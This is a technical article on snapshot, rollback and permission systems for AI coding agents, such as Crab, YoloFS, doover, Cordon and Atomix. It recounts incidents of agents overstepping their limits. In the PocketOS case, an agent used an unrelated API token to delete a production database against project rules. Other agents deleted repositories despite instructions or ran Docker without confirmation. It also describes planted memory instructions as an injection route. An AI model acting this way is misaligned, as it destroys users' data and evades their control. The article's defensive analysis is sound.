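Those runs were searches in which an agent tried a fix for a software bug, went back and tried another, with an average of about 28 restores per run. A developer who undoes one command a week would hardly notice the difference between two milliseconds and E2B's 0.42 seconds, and would gain more from saves that cause no pause. DeltaBox also saves only the files in the task's repository, so it would not undo a change to `~/.bashrc`. Without limits on the number of templates, memory use in one test grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves.

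### Crab saves only when something has changed

Most turns don't need a snapshot, because the agent only reads files or runs a search. The command text doesn't reliably identify these turns. Of the 12,483 shell commands that Wu and colleagues recorded, only 5.3% contained a redirection and 1.0% ran in the background.

Crab therefore uses eBPF to observe what each turn did. It places a relay between the agent and its model, and treats the agent's next request as the end of the turn. Crab then checks whether any files or processes differ from the last save, ignoring temporary files that the turn created and deleted. Depending on what changed, it saves the files, the processes, both or neither, using ZFS for files and CRIU for processes. If the model's response arrives during the save, Crab holds it back until the save finishes, so no new command can run without a recovery point.

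The researchers checked these decisions by hand on 2,063 turns. Crab detected all 575 turns that had changed files and all 99 that had changed processes. It made 34 unnecessary file snapshots, which took only tens of milliseconds each. The result may not extend to every program, because Crab observes ordinary system calls and might not detect file changes made by a tool that writes through io_uring.

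When Claude Code ran terminal tasks, Crab saved nothing in 87% of turns, only files in 5%, and everything in 8%. The other two agents in the study changed files more often, and Crab saved nothing in 70% of one agent's turns and 75% of the other's.

Wu and colleagues report that Crab raises correct recovery from 8% to 100%. The 8% is for an agent called iFlow-cli when the system restored only the conversation and no files. For each agent, the researchers selected 100 tasks it had already solved, replayed the recorded sessions and crashed the sandbox once at a random point in each. They counted a recovery as correct if the task still passed its checks at the end.

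| Agent and tasks | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal tasks | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow-cli, terminal tasks | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, software bugs | 9% | 100% | 100% |

For anyone who already takes file snapshots, the relevant comparison is between Crab and the middle column. Saving processes made a large difference on the terminal tasks, which often depend on a program running in the background, but none on the software bugs, where only the final source code mattered. File snapshots may therefore be enough for ordinary programming.

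Replay can also understate how well the weaker methods work, because a recorded session can't adapt to a missing file. In a smaller test on 50 terminal tasks, recovery from the conversation alone succeeded in 6% of replays but in 28% of runs with a live model, which could repair some of the damage. When files were restored too, recovery succeeded in 48% of replays but only 34% of live runs. The researchers suggest that the live agent noticed missing state and made further changes while trying to correct it.

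The test also measures recovery from a crash, which kills every process. After a harmful command, the processes are usually still running, and the user wants to reverse their effects. Crab can restore an earlier state for this purpose, but the 100% result doesn't measure how well that works. The researchers did calculate how much time a one-second rollback would have saved in two recorded sessions where an agent had cleaned up after its own mistakes. It would have cut the total from 434 seconds to 307 in the QEMU task, and by 3% in the other session, which involved only files. Both calculations assume that the agent would have known when to roll back and would have continued in the same way.

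Even with one crash per task, sessions using Crab took at most 1.9% longer than sessions with no crashes and no snapshots. Sessions that saved everything after every turn took up to 3.78 times as long, but only when 96 sandboxes on one server competed for the disks. With 16 sandboxes, Claude Code's median time was 107 seconds whether the system saved everything or nothing. For one developer with one agent and a fast disk, saving everything may be reasonable.

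### How much storage snapshots need

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, warns users of its evaluation platform that storage grows with the number of test runs, multiplied by the snapshots per run and the size of the data in each. For a single session, that leaves

storage = number of snapshots × data saved per snapshot

Saving a full copy of a 2 GB project for each of 200 commands takes 400 GB. A copy-on-write system saves only what changed. Dong and colleagues measured an average change of 0.005% of the data per command for agents fixing software bugs. At that rate, the snapshots would take 0.1 MB per command, or 20 MB for the session.

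The average is misleading for sessions with builds or large files. The table shows the same small edits with one kind of work added at a time.

| Session of 200 commands | Full copies | Copy-on-write by file | Copy-on-write by block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits only | 400 GB | About 20 MB | About 20 MB |
| Also ten builds that each rewrite 300 MB | 400 GB | About 3 GB | About 3 GB |
| Also 20 changes of one row in a 1 GB database | 400 GB | About 20 GB | About 20 MB |

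The two kinds of copy-on-write differ in the database row. YoloFS stores a new copy of the whole file each time a command in a new generation opens it for writing, so 20 changes take up 20 GB. ZFS, Btrfs and DeltaBox store only the changed blocks, perhaps a few dozen kilobytes per change. Builds take up the same space either way because they write new data. Leaving build output out of the snapshots, as Hermes does, would save most of that 3 GB, and the user could run the build again after a restore.

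Memory can take up more space than files. Wu and colleagues cite a baseline of about 185 MB for an agent's sandbox. Saving all of it after each of 200 commands would take 37 GB. Dong and colleagues found that 12.2% of memory changed in an average step, so saving only the changes would take about 4.5 GB. Crab saved everything in 8% of Claude Code's turns. Saving the full 185 MB at that rate would take about 3 GB. These figures come from different workloads, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

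A snapshot needs no extra space to preserve deleted files, but deleting them doesn't free any space either. If an agent deletes 500 GB of old recordings at the user's request, a Btrfs or ZFS disk stays as full as before until someone deletes every snapshot that still contains the recordings.

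## Restore files after a harmful change

A hurried recovery can do more damage than the original mistake. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code deleted a project's `.git` folder, including at least 76 commits that the user had not uploaded, and then discarded all the code while trying to recover. In another, Gemini overwrote large files with fragments of their old contents, then made the loss worse by running `git checkout` to try to repair them.

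A safer recovery has seven steps:

1. Pause the agent and every process it started.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the damaged files.
3. Find the first harmful change.
4. Choose a recovery point from before that change.
5. Restore the files.
6. Check the result.
7. Let the agent resume.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on agents, but skipping a step causes predictable trouble.

### Pause first, then save the evidence

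An agent that keeps running can repeat the damage. One Codex user in the same collection lost an entire project folder four times in one session, despite explicit instructions not to delete anything. A running agent may also write to the files during the restore, leaving a mixture of old and new versions.

At this stage, pausing the processes is better than killing them. On Linux, a paused server may still have a deleted log open, and killing the server could destroy the only copy.

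Other programs should write to the disk as little as possible, because new files may overwrite the remains of deleted ones. Recovery programs can search for those remains, but they are a last resort. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports losing a project and the Git folders with its recent commits. The recovery program PhotoRec could recover individual files but not the whole project.

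The next step is to copy the event record, the session's transcript, any scripts the agent wrote and the damaged files, preferably to another disk. The damaged files include good work from after the recovery point, which some restore tools delete. The transcript can also contain lost text. When Codex cut 3,000 lines from a file and the editor's revert button failed, the user recovered the text from the conversation history. A Cursor user couldn't do this because the agent deleted the project and then crashed, destroying both the chat history and the checkpoints.

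### Find the first harmful change

Harm may begin well before anyone notices it. *Survivor* (2019), a system for restoring services after a break-in, uses the first related alert to estimate when the harm began. It assumes that the last state saved before that alert is safe, and it uses a log to restore only the files that the affected service has modified. This works if the detector reacts quickly. With agents, the first alert may come hours after the first harmful write, or may never come, for example when an agent replaces a source file with a stub.

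With an event record, the user can start from a damaged file, find the tool call that changed it, and see everything else that call changed. Security researchers have long traced break-ins this way. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) describes Backtracker, a 2003 tool that logs operating-system events and links them in a graph so that an administrator can trace an intrusion to its source.

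The search should continue past the first damaged project file. Suppose a malicious instruction from a web page entered the agent's memory file at 09:30, and the agent followed it at 10:20 by deleting a folder. Restoring the folder from a 10:00 snapshot recovers the deleted files, but restoring the memory file from that snapshot also restores the malicious instruction.

Without an event record, the user can find where the damage began with a binary search of the snapshots. They check the middle snapshot, then the middle of whichever half must contain that point, and repeat until they reach the first damaged snapshot. Eight checks are enough for 200 snapshots. The method needs a reliable check, such as a test that fails only when the damage is present. It can give the wrong answer if the agent damaged a file, repaired it and damaged it again.

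### Choose a recovery point

A recent recovery point may already contain the damage, while an older one discards more legitimate work. That discarded work is the rollback loss. In the following example, the system takes a snapshot every hour.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Snapshot |
| 10:20 | The agent's cleanup command removes 150 of the 1,000 products in `prices.csv` |
| 10:40 | The agent creates `summary.md`, which gives the number of products as 850 |
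| 11:00 | Snapshot |
| 11:15 | The user adds two pages to `notes.txt` |
| 11:30 | The user corrects one price in `prices.csv` |
| 12:00 | Snapshot |
| 12:10 | The user notices the missing products |

The user can restore all three files from one snapshot or undo only the harmful change:

| Action | `prices.csv` | `summary.md` | `notes.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything from 12:00 | 850 products, corrected price | 850 products | New pages kept |
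| Restore everything from 11:00 | 850 products, old price | 850 products | New pages lost |
| Restore everything from 10:00 | 1,000 products, old price | Missing | New pages lost |
| Restore only `prices.csv` from 10:00 | 1,000 products, old price | 850 products | New pages kept |
| Restore only `prices.csv`, then reapply the correction and recreate the summary | 1,000 products, corrected price | 1,000 products | New pages kept |

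The 11:00 snapshot is the worst choice because it discards the user's work and still contains the damage. A user who doesn't know when the harm began could easily pick it as a compromise.

When the starting time is uncertain, the user has to weigh the two risks. Let *p* be the probability that the newer of two snapshots contains the damage, D the cost of restoring it and discovering the damage later, and G the value of the extra work that the older snapshot would discard. If the older snapshot is certainly clean, it is the better choice when

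*p* × D > G

If *p* is 20% and restoring the older snapshot loses one more hour of work, going back further is worthwhile only if a failed restore would waste more than five hours. Checking first often wastes less time. The user can copy the newer snapshot to a separate folder, inspect it there, and go back further only if it is damaged.

### Undo only the harmful change

Restoring only `prices.csv` keeps the user's notes but leaves the price list inconsistent with `summary.md`. The price list has 1,000 products, but the summary still gives the total as 850. The cleanup command did not change `summary.md` directly, so a search for files that the command changed would not find it.

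The saved copy of the damaged files helps the user reapply the price correction. The 11:00 and 12:00 versions of `prices.csv` differ only in the price that the user corrected, so comparing them shows what to reapply. The summary is also easy to recreate if the user realises that it depends on the price list.

A system could find such dependencies by tracking which files each process reads and writes. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control* describes a similar approach in Taser, a 2005 recovery system that used the audit log to link processes, files and network connections, then restored selected files. Gyawali and colleagues expect that detecting conflicts between applications would require hints from the applications and extensive tracing, including of every file read.

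This kind of tracking probably finds too many dependencies in an agent's work. Once the agent has read `prices.csv`, the file's contents are in the conversation, and any later edit might depend on them. Chen and colleagues found read-to-write links even in clean runs. A selective undo that reversed every change with such a link could discard nearly as much as a full restore.

*Ancora* (2025), a recovery system for web applications, traces the files an attack changed and overwrites the damaged ones from a clean backup in folders meant only for the application's own files. In folders where visitors also store data, it replays legitimate requests to preserve legitimate work. An agent's `make report` command could be replayed the same way after the price list is restored. Asking the model to redo an edit is less predictable because it may write something different the second time. The user's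 own typing has to be recovered from a saved copy.

### Keep saved states out of the agent's reach

A well-chosen recovery point is no help if the agent has deleted it. Chen and colleagues tested this with an agent's self-state. They took a snapshot after a session, made one legitimate update, damaged the files and restored them. They stored the backups under either a separate account or the agent's own. In half the cases, the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach.

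| Backup storage | Ordinary corruption | Corruption and destruction of backups |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Restored | Restored |
| Agent's own account | Restored | Not restored |

In the three successful cases, the restored files matched the originals byte for byte and passed a separate health check. A repeat of the test with protected storage covered eight attacks on different files and with different operations, and all eight restores succeeded. The test is small, but its main result follows from how permissions work. An agent that can delete its backups can prevent recovery, and the operating system can block this attack by denying the agent access to them.

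Every successful restore also discarded the one legitimate update, because the researchers had placed it after the snapshot. To estimate the loss in ordinary use, they counted how many distinct parts of the agent's self-state changed during 236 clean sessions:

| Workload | Sessions | Mean changed | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Research questions | 60 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
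| Operations | 66 | 2.09 | 2 | 3 |
| General assistance | 50 | 0.74 | 0 | 3 |

Undoing a whole session would therefore discard about two memory, instruction or configuration changes on average for an operations agent, and usually none for a coding agent. These numbers exclude project files, so the coding figure leaves out all the code the agent wrote. A one-word edit and a long rewrite each count as one change. Multiplying these numbers by the number of sessions since a backup would overstate the loss, because several sessions may change the same file.

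The experiment began with a known good recovery point, which a user rarely has. Chen and colleagues did not test how to find when corruption began, repair part of a file, or restore several related files to a consistent state. They list restore time as a measurement but give no figure for it.

In practice, protected storage needs a service that runs under a separate account. The harness can request snapshots from it but cannot change or delete them. This protection fails if the agent can gain administrator rights. Zhong and colleagues include a report that Codex ran Docker commands without confirmation, which effectively gave it those rights on the computer. Backing up to another machine that fetches the files itself avoids this problem, as long as the agent has no login there.

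The service must also keep old versions long enough for the user to notice the harm. If it deletes old versions after seven days and the user discovers that a configuration file was reset ten days ago, every remaining copy contains the reset.

### When undo destroys data

Restoring an earlier state can delete files created since then, even if the user wants to keep them. A *Bug Report* on Google's forum for AI developers describes a "Restore" button beside earlier messages in a conversation. According to the user who posted it, the confirmation box offered to delete files that the agent had created or changed in later turns, and accepting deleted those files instead of restoring their earlier contents.

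The report comes from one user, and its steps don't show whether the example file, `About.tsx`, existed at the chosen point. Deleting the file would be a normal part of restoring that point if the agent created it later, but a serious fault if it already existed. Either way, the user's request for a comparison of old and new contents before confirming is sensible.

Other tools have had similar faults. Zhong and colleagues list reports that one version of the coding agent Cline deleted recently edited files when the user cancelled a task. When another user clicked "Reject" on changes proposed in Cursor, the editor deleted the source file, although the AI had not created it.

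An undo tool can also overwrite edits that the user made after the harmful change. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* keeps snapshots in a shadow Git repository in the user's home folder. Its undo command restores every file that differs from a snapshot, which could include files that the user has since edited.

doover, an undo tool for Claude Code's shell commands, has several protections against these faults. It saves files before commands that it considers destructive, and the user can later undo one command by its number. If a file has changed since that command, doover refuses the undo and gives the reason. The `--dry-run` option lists what an undo would do without doing it, and `--force` overrides the refusal.

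In the price-list example, doover would refuse to undo the 10:20 cleanup because the user edited `prices.csv` at 11:30. Forcing the undo would lose the corrected price. The conflict check would not warn about `summary.md`, because the cleanup command never touched that file.

doover builds the restored files next to the damaged ones and then swaps them in, so a crash during the restore leaves the current files as they were. It checks each saved file's hash first, and by default it won't replace a full folder with an incomplete snapshot. The user can also reverse an undo with `doover redo`, which requires a saved copy of the files as they were before the undo. Any restore tool should take such a snapshot first, since the user may discover only afterwards that they chose the wrong recovery point.

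These protections are meant to guard against mistakes. doover's saved states are on the same disk as the originals and belong to the same user account, so an agent could delete them. By default, the tool keeps only seven days of history, up to 5 GiB.

### Check the files before the agent resumes

A restore can finish without an error and still leave files missing or inconsistent. The user should compare the restored files with the hashes saved at the recovery point, account for any differences, and then run the program or its tests. If the agent resumes before this check, it may build on damaged files, and a second restore would discard that work.

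The agent's conversation must also match the files. *Safe to Resume?* describes how Cline can restore the files, the task history or both. Restoring only the files leaves the conversation out of date, as rewinding does in Claude Code. Restoring both avoids this but removes the record of the mistake, so the agent may run the same harmful command again unless the user explains what happened.

The cause needs fixing before the agent resumes work. *Survivor* restricts a restored service's privileges so that the attacker can't simply repeat the attack. For an agent, this could mean blocking writes to the damaged folder, correcting the cleanup script or removing a planted instruction from its memory.

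### Recover from the junction deletion

In the junction case, the script had finished before the agent reported the damage, so pausing then would not have prevented any of the deletions. It would still have reduced new writes to the disk and stopped the agent from trying its own repair. The script's log would have identified the deleted paths, and any complete state saved before the script started would have been a good recovery point.

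The difficulty was finding such a state, because the script had deleted Git's object store along with the live files.

| Saved state | What would have survived |
|---|---|
| Local commits, branches and stashes | Nothing usable, since their contents were in the object store |
| Linked Git worktree | Its current files if the script didn't reach them, but no history |
| Claude Code's checkpoints | Only files changed with built-in tools |
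| Shadow repository outside the project | The working files it had saved, but not the project's own history |
| Full clone or remote repository | Commits up to the last copy or upload |
| Snapshot of the whole drive | Files and Git history up to the snapshot |

Git's manual describes a linked worktree as another working folder attached to the same repository, even though it looks like a second copy of the project. A full clone on another disk would have survived damage to that repository because it has its own object store.

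The user report *Recurring Git Index Corruption in Google AI Studio App Workspaces* shows how useful a separate copy can be. When Git stopped working in the original folder, the user moved the source changes into clean clones and uploaded them from there. This worked because the remote repository had the history and the damaged folder still had the recent files, both of which the developer in the junction case had lost.

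A whole-drive snapshot can also preserve Git history. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Gemini deleted a backup of a `.git` folder, and only a ZFS snapshot could bring back the local commits. Windows has a similar feature, shadow copies, which would have helped if it had been turned on for that drive and had saved a recent state.

doover doesn't run natively on Windows, but its published limits suggest that it might have struggled with a project this size. It can't predict which files a Python script will change, so it saves the working folder first. At its stated 0.19 milliseconds per file, saving 55,550 files would take about 10.6 seconds, while the default limit is five. The snapshot would stop after about 26,000 files, and by default doover would refuse to restore from it.

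The restore program should restore the live project first, check it, and then recreate each junction as a link without writing through it. If it recreated the junctions first and then restored the mirror's files through them, it could overwrite live files with older test copies.

In an earlier case in the collection, Claude Code followed junctions while removing worktrees and deleted folders from a user's Windows profile. Anthropic's documentation now states that removing a worktree on Windows deletes only the link. This protection covers Claude Code's own worktree cleanup, but not a cleanup script the agent writes.

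### Practise with a restore drill

Some restore tools fail when the user needs them. In another report, a corrupted shadow repository disabled Cline's checkpoint restores in every workspace. Practicing a restore on a disposable copy of a project can reveal such faults before real work is at risk.

The tester records the hash and permissions of every file, takes a snapshot and then causes several kinds of damage. They might delete a folder, replace a source file with a stub, reset a configuration file, make another file unreadable and remove `.git/objects`. They then make a few legitimate edits, including one to a damaged file. The tester should also use the agent's account to try to delete the backups, which should fail.

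Someone who doesn't know what the tester damaged then carries out all seven steps. They find the recovery point themselves, because Chen and colleagues did not test that part.

Afterwards, the tester compares every restored file's hash with the original and looks for missing and extra files. They compare permissions separately, because a file may have the right contents but be unreadable. Legitimate edits that disappeared count as rollback loss. The tester then runs the application check, which includes starting the program, running its tests and using `git fsck` to look for missing or damaged Git objects. Both checks are needed because tests may pass even if documents are missing, and a byte comparison of `prices.csv` would not reveal the outdated summary.

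The tester should time each step separately, starting when someone notices the harm. If copying takes 2 minutes but finding a clean snapshot takes 40, faster storage will hardly help. A better event record or more frequent snapshots could save much more time.

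## Block effects that restoring files cannot reverse

Restoring files returns the user's disk to an earlier state, but it doesn't change anything on other computers or take back information that has already left the disk.

| Effect | What remains after a file restore | What can still limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a secret | A copy in the conversation | Replacing the password or key |
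| The agent sends a secret to someone | The recipient's copy | Replacing it and checking whether anyone has used it |
| The agent deletes a remote database or volume | The deletion | The hosting provider's backups or a delay before deletion |
| The agent sends a message | The recipient's copy | A correction |
| The agent publishes a software package | Copies that people have installed | Withdrawing the version and warning its users |

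Reading a secret can already leak it, because `cat .env` sends the passwords to the model, which may run on a company's servers.

Someone has to decide whether to allow these effects before they happen, because even a fast reaction comes too late. When a script deletes files one at a time, a monitor that pauses it after 100 deletions saves the remaining files, but a single request can delete a whole database before a monitor reacts. Ransomware signals such as the write rate and the entropy of new file contents don't help either, because the request changes no local files.

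### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies and similar businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its database on a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. The volume was deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production volume. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS uses for testing. The agent ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also carried permission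 to delete volumes. The agent used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to call Railway's `volumeDelete` command. Railway required no confirmation, and the call deleted the production volume in what Crane says was nine seconds.

Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so Crane believed they were gone too. The most recent other backup he could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

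The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, but the mistake is plausible.

### What Crane and Railway later said

Crane published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Early news reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* therefore described the backups as lost. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your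 AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all their data again.

Abdelwahab doesn't say which backups Railway used to restore PocketOS's data. He writes that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer. He also writes that the old API command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which could mean that they still existed.

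Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane claims that every token gives full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious when a user created a token. In both versions, a token intended for managing domains could delete a production database.

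Railway has since made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already were. It now also delays the deletion of backups. This is a good remedy because it works regardless of the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't cover commands inside a database. In the Railway forum post *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asks for help after a database command destroyed a business's tables. The reply distinguishes this from the PocketOS case, in which the agent deleted the volume itself. After a `DROP SCHEMA`, the volume still exists, so there is no deleted volume to restore.

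### Why an overlay would not have helped

Running Cursor inside an overlay of the whole disk would not have saved PocketOS's volume, because the `curl` request deleted it on Railway's servers. The overlay's writable layer would have held only the agent's edits to local files, so aborting the session would have undone only those. A local snapshot would have failed for the same reason, unless it contained a recent copy of the database. A daily copy in protected storage that the token couldn't reach would have limited the loss to a day's bookings.

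Preventing the deletion required blocking the agent from opening the file that contained the token, blocking it from sending the request, or having Railway reject the request. A filesystem can do only the first.

### Permission by path

YoloFS stages writes for later review, but staging can't undo a read. Zhong and colleagues therefore let the user set one of five policies for any file or folder:

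- `allow` permits reading, writing, running programs and changing folders.
- `write-ask` permits reading and running, but asks the user before a write.
- `read-only` permits reading and running, and refuses writes.
- `ask` puts every access to the user.
- `deny` refuses every access.

A folder's policy applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. A user might set `ask` for the home folder, `allow` for the project and `deny` for the project's `.env` file. The agent could then edit `main.py` freely but could not open `.env` with `cat`, Python or any other command.

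When a file access needs approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer once or save the answer as a rule. As with commits, the agent can't approve its own requests. The user can also change rules while the agent works. With Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can reach, a running program can add restrictions but never remove them, so the user has to restart the program to give it more access. YoloFS also records refused accesses in the session journal, which helps the agent work out why a command failed.

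By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a file in their home folder, but not before it opens one in the project. If PocketOS's token was in the home folder, YoloFS would have asked Crane about a file that had nothing to do with the task. If it was in the project, the agent could have read it without Crane being asked, unless he had already added a rule.

A path rule also doesn't control what happens after a program reads the file. If a deployment script needs the token, the user has to allow access, and the agent can then send the token anywhere. Zhong and colleagues leave it to other tools to control network access.

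These are the overall results of their 112 routine file tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions. The difference in completed tasks was about one task in 112, which is too small to matter. Codex did equally well on interruptions by trying each command in its sandbox and asking only if the sandbox blocked it, so it needed more tool calls.

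The averages don't show that the prompts differ in scope. Codex prompts the user to approve a command, and in one example it offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would approve every later in-place edit made with that command. A saved answer in YoloFS applies to one path, whichever command uses it.

The test program always chose "allow", and "don't ask again" when that was an option, so we still don't know whether a tired user would have refused the PocketOS token.

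### Six ways to change a memory file

Writes to some local files also need to be allowed or blocked before they happen. If an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory, a protected backup can restore the memory, but by then the agent may have followed the instruction and sent a secret to someone. Blocking the attacker's write would prevent the leak.

Chen and colleagues tested five ways to protect the file `MEMORY.md`. Using the agent's account, they tried to overwrite it, add to it, empty it, rename another file over it, delete it, and restore write permission before overwriting it.

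| Protection | Operations blocked | Operations that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file that the agent's account owns | Overwrite, add, cut | Rename over, delete, restore permission and overwrite |
| Read-only file that the administrator owns | Overwrite, add, cut, restore permission and overwrite | Rename over, delete |
| Immutable flag | All six | None |
| AppArmor | All six | None |
| Landlock | All six | None |

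The read-only modes fail because Linux normally checks permission on the folder, not the file, when a program renames or deletes something. An agent that can't write to `MEMORY.md` can write `new.md` and rename it to `MEMORY.md`. The immutable flag prevents this by forbidding any change to the file until an administrator removes the flag. Landlock and AppArmor, which gives each program a list of permitted file operations, also prevent it.

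All three complete protections also refused a legitimate update that the operator had approved. As with the detectors, a rule that received only the account, the file and the operation couldn't distinguish the approved write from the malicious one. These protections alone therefore can't give a user a memory file that the agent can update but can't corrupt.

Chen and colleagues propose making the update a separate step. The agent could send its proposed change to a trusted program, the only one allowed to write the file, or it could save changes only during a set update phase. They have not tested either idea. YoloFS's `write-ask` policy is a simple version of such a step, but it asks for approval without showing the new text. A user who sees only a request from Python to write to `MEMORY.md` can't tell a useful note from a planted instruction.

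### Hold external actions until the task is complete

The same trade-off applies to the network. Blocking it entirely would have saved PocketOS's volume, but it would also have stopped the agent from installing packages or deploying code. A transaction is a compromise that groups a task's actions, holds back those that can't be undone, and releases them only if the whole group passes a check.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around the harness's tool calls. Cordon applies file changes to a separate copy and puts messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each action. Suppose an agent reads a log that contains an API key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable alone, and a filter on the message might not recognise the key if the summary has altered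 it. Cordon can stop the message because it can trace it back to the log.

In the paper's notation, a transaction T can commit only under this condition:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

C stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at that moment. E is the set of external actions, which must all still be in the outbox. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which must be reversible. Once Cordon releases an external action, it can only record the action and help someone compensate for it, for example by sending a correction.

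The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An agent without protection did harm in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers wrote the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. Only 18 involved secrets leaving the computer, and the rest involved local files. None involved deleting a remote database. On ordinary benchmark tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it. In the risky workflows, approving every request raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

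Cordon's default setting blocks network access for shell commands, so it would probably have stopped the PocketOS request. If Crane had allowed connections to Railway for other work, the outcome would have depended on whether Cordon recognised this request as a deletion.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings at once because the agent can cancel them, although cancelling may cost a fee and the hotel sees the booking in the meantime. It holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. It also buffers local changes that can wait, such as some file writes, until the commit.

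While an action is held, the agent gets a placeholder instead of the real reply, so it can't take any step that depends on that reply until the transaction commits.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the email gate by making transactions fail in five ways, 100 times each, and counting the messages that still went out.

| Method | Messages sent despite the failure |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 of 500 |
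| Compensation alone | 400 of 500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages it should have sent. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero leaks once the researchers had written special code for the email tool. The 300 leaks show how much depends on how the developer labels each tool. If a transaction holds two emails, the first may go out before the second fails, and Atomix can't recall it.

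Atomix controls only calls that pass through its adapters, small pieces of code that connect it to each tool, so a `curl` command from an ordinary shell would have bypassed it. Even with an adapter for Railway, Atomix would have held the volume deletion only until the task was ready to commit. It doesn't evaluate whether an action is sensible, though a developer can add a check that runs before the commit. Without such a check, Atomix would have released the deletion, because the PocketOS agent had chosen it as part of its fix.
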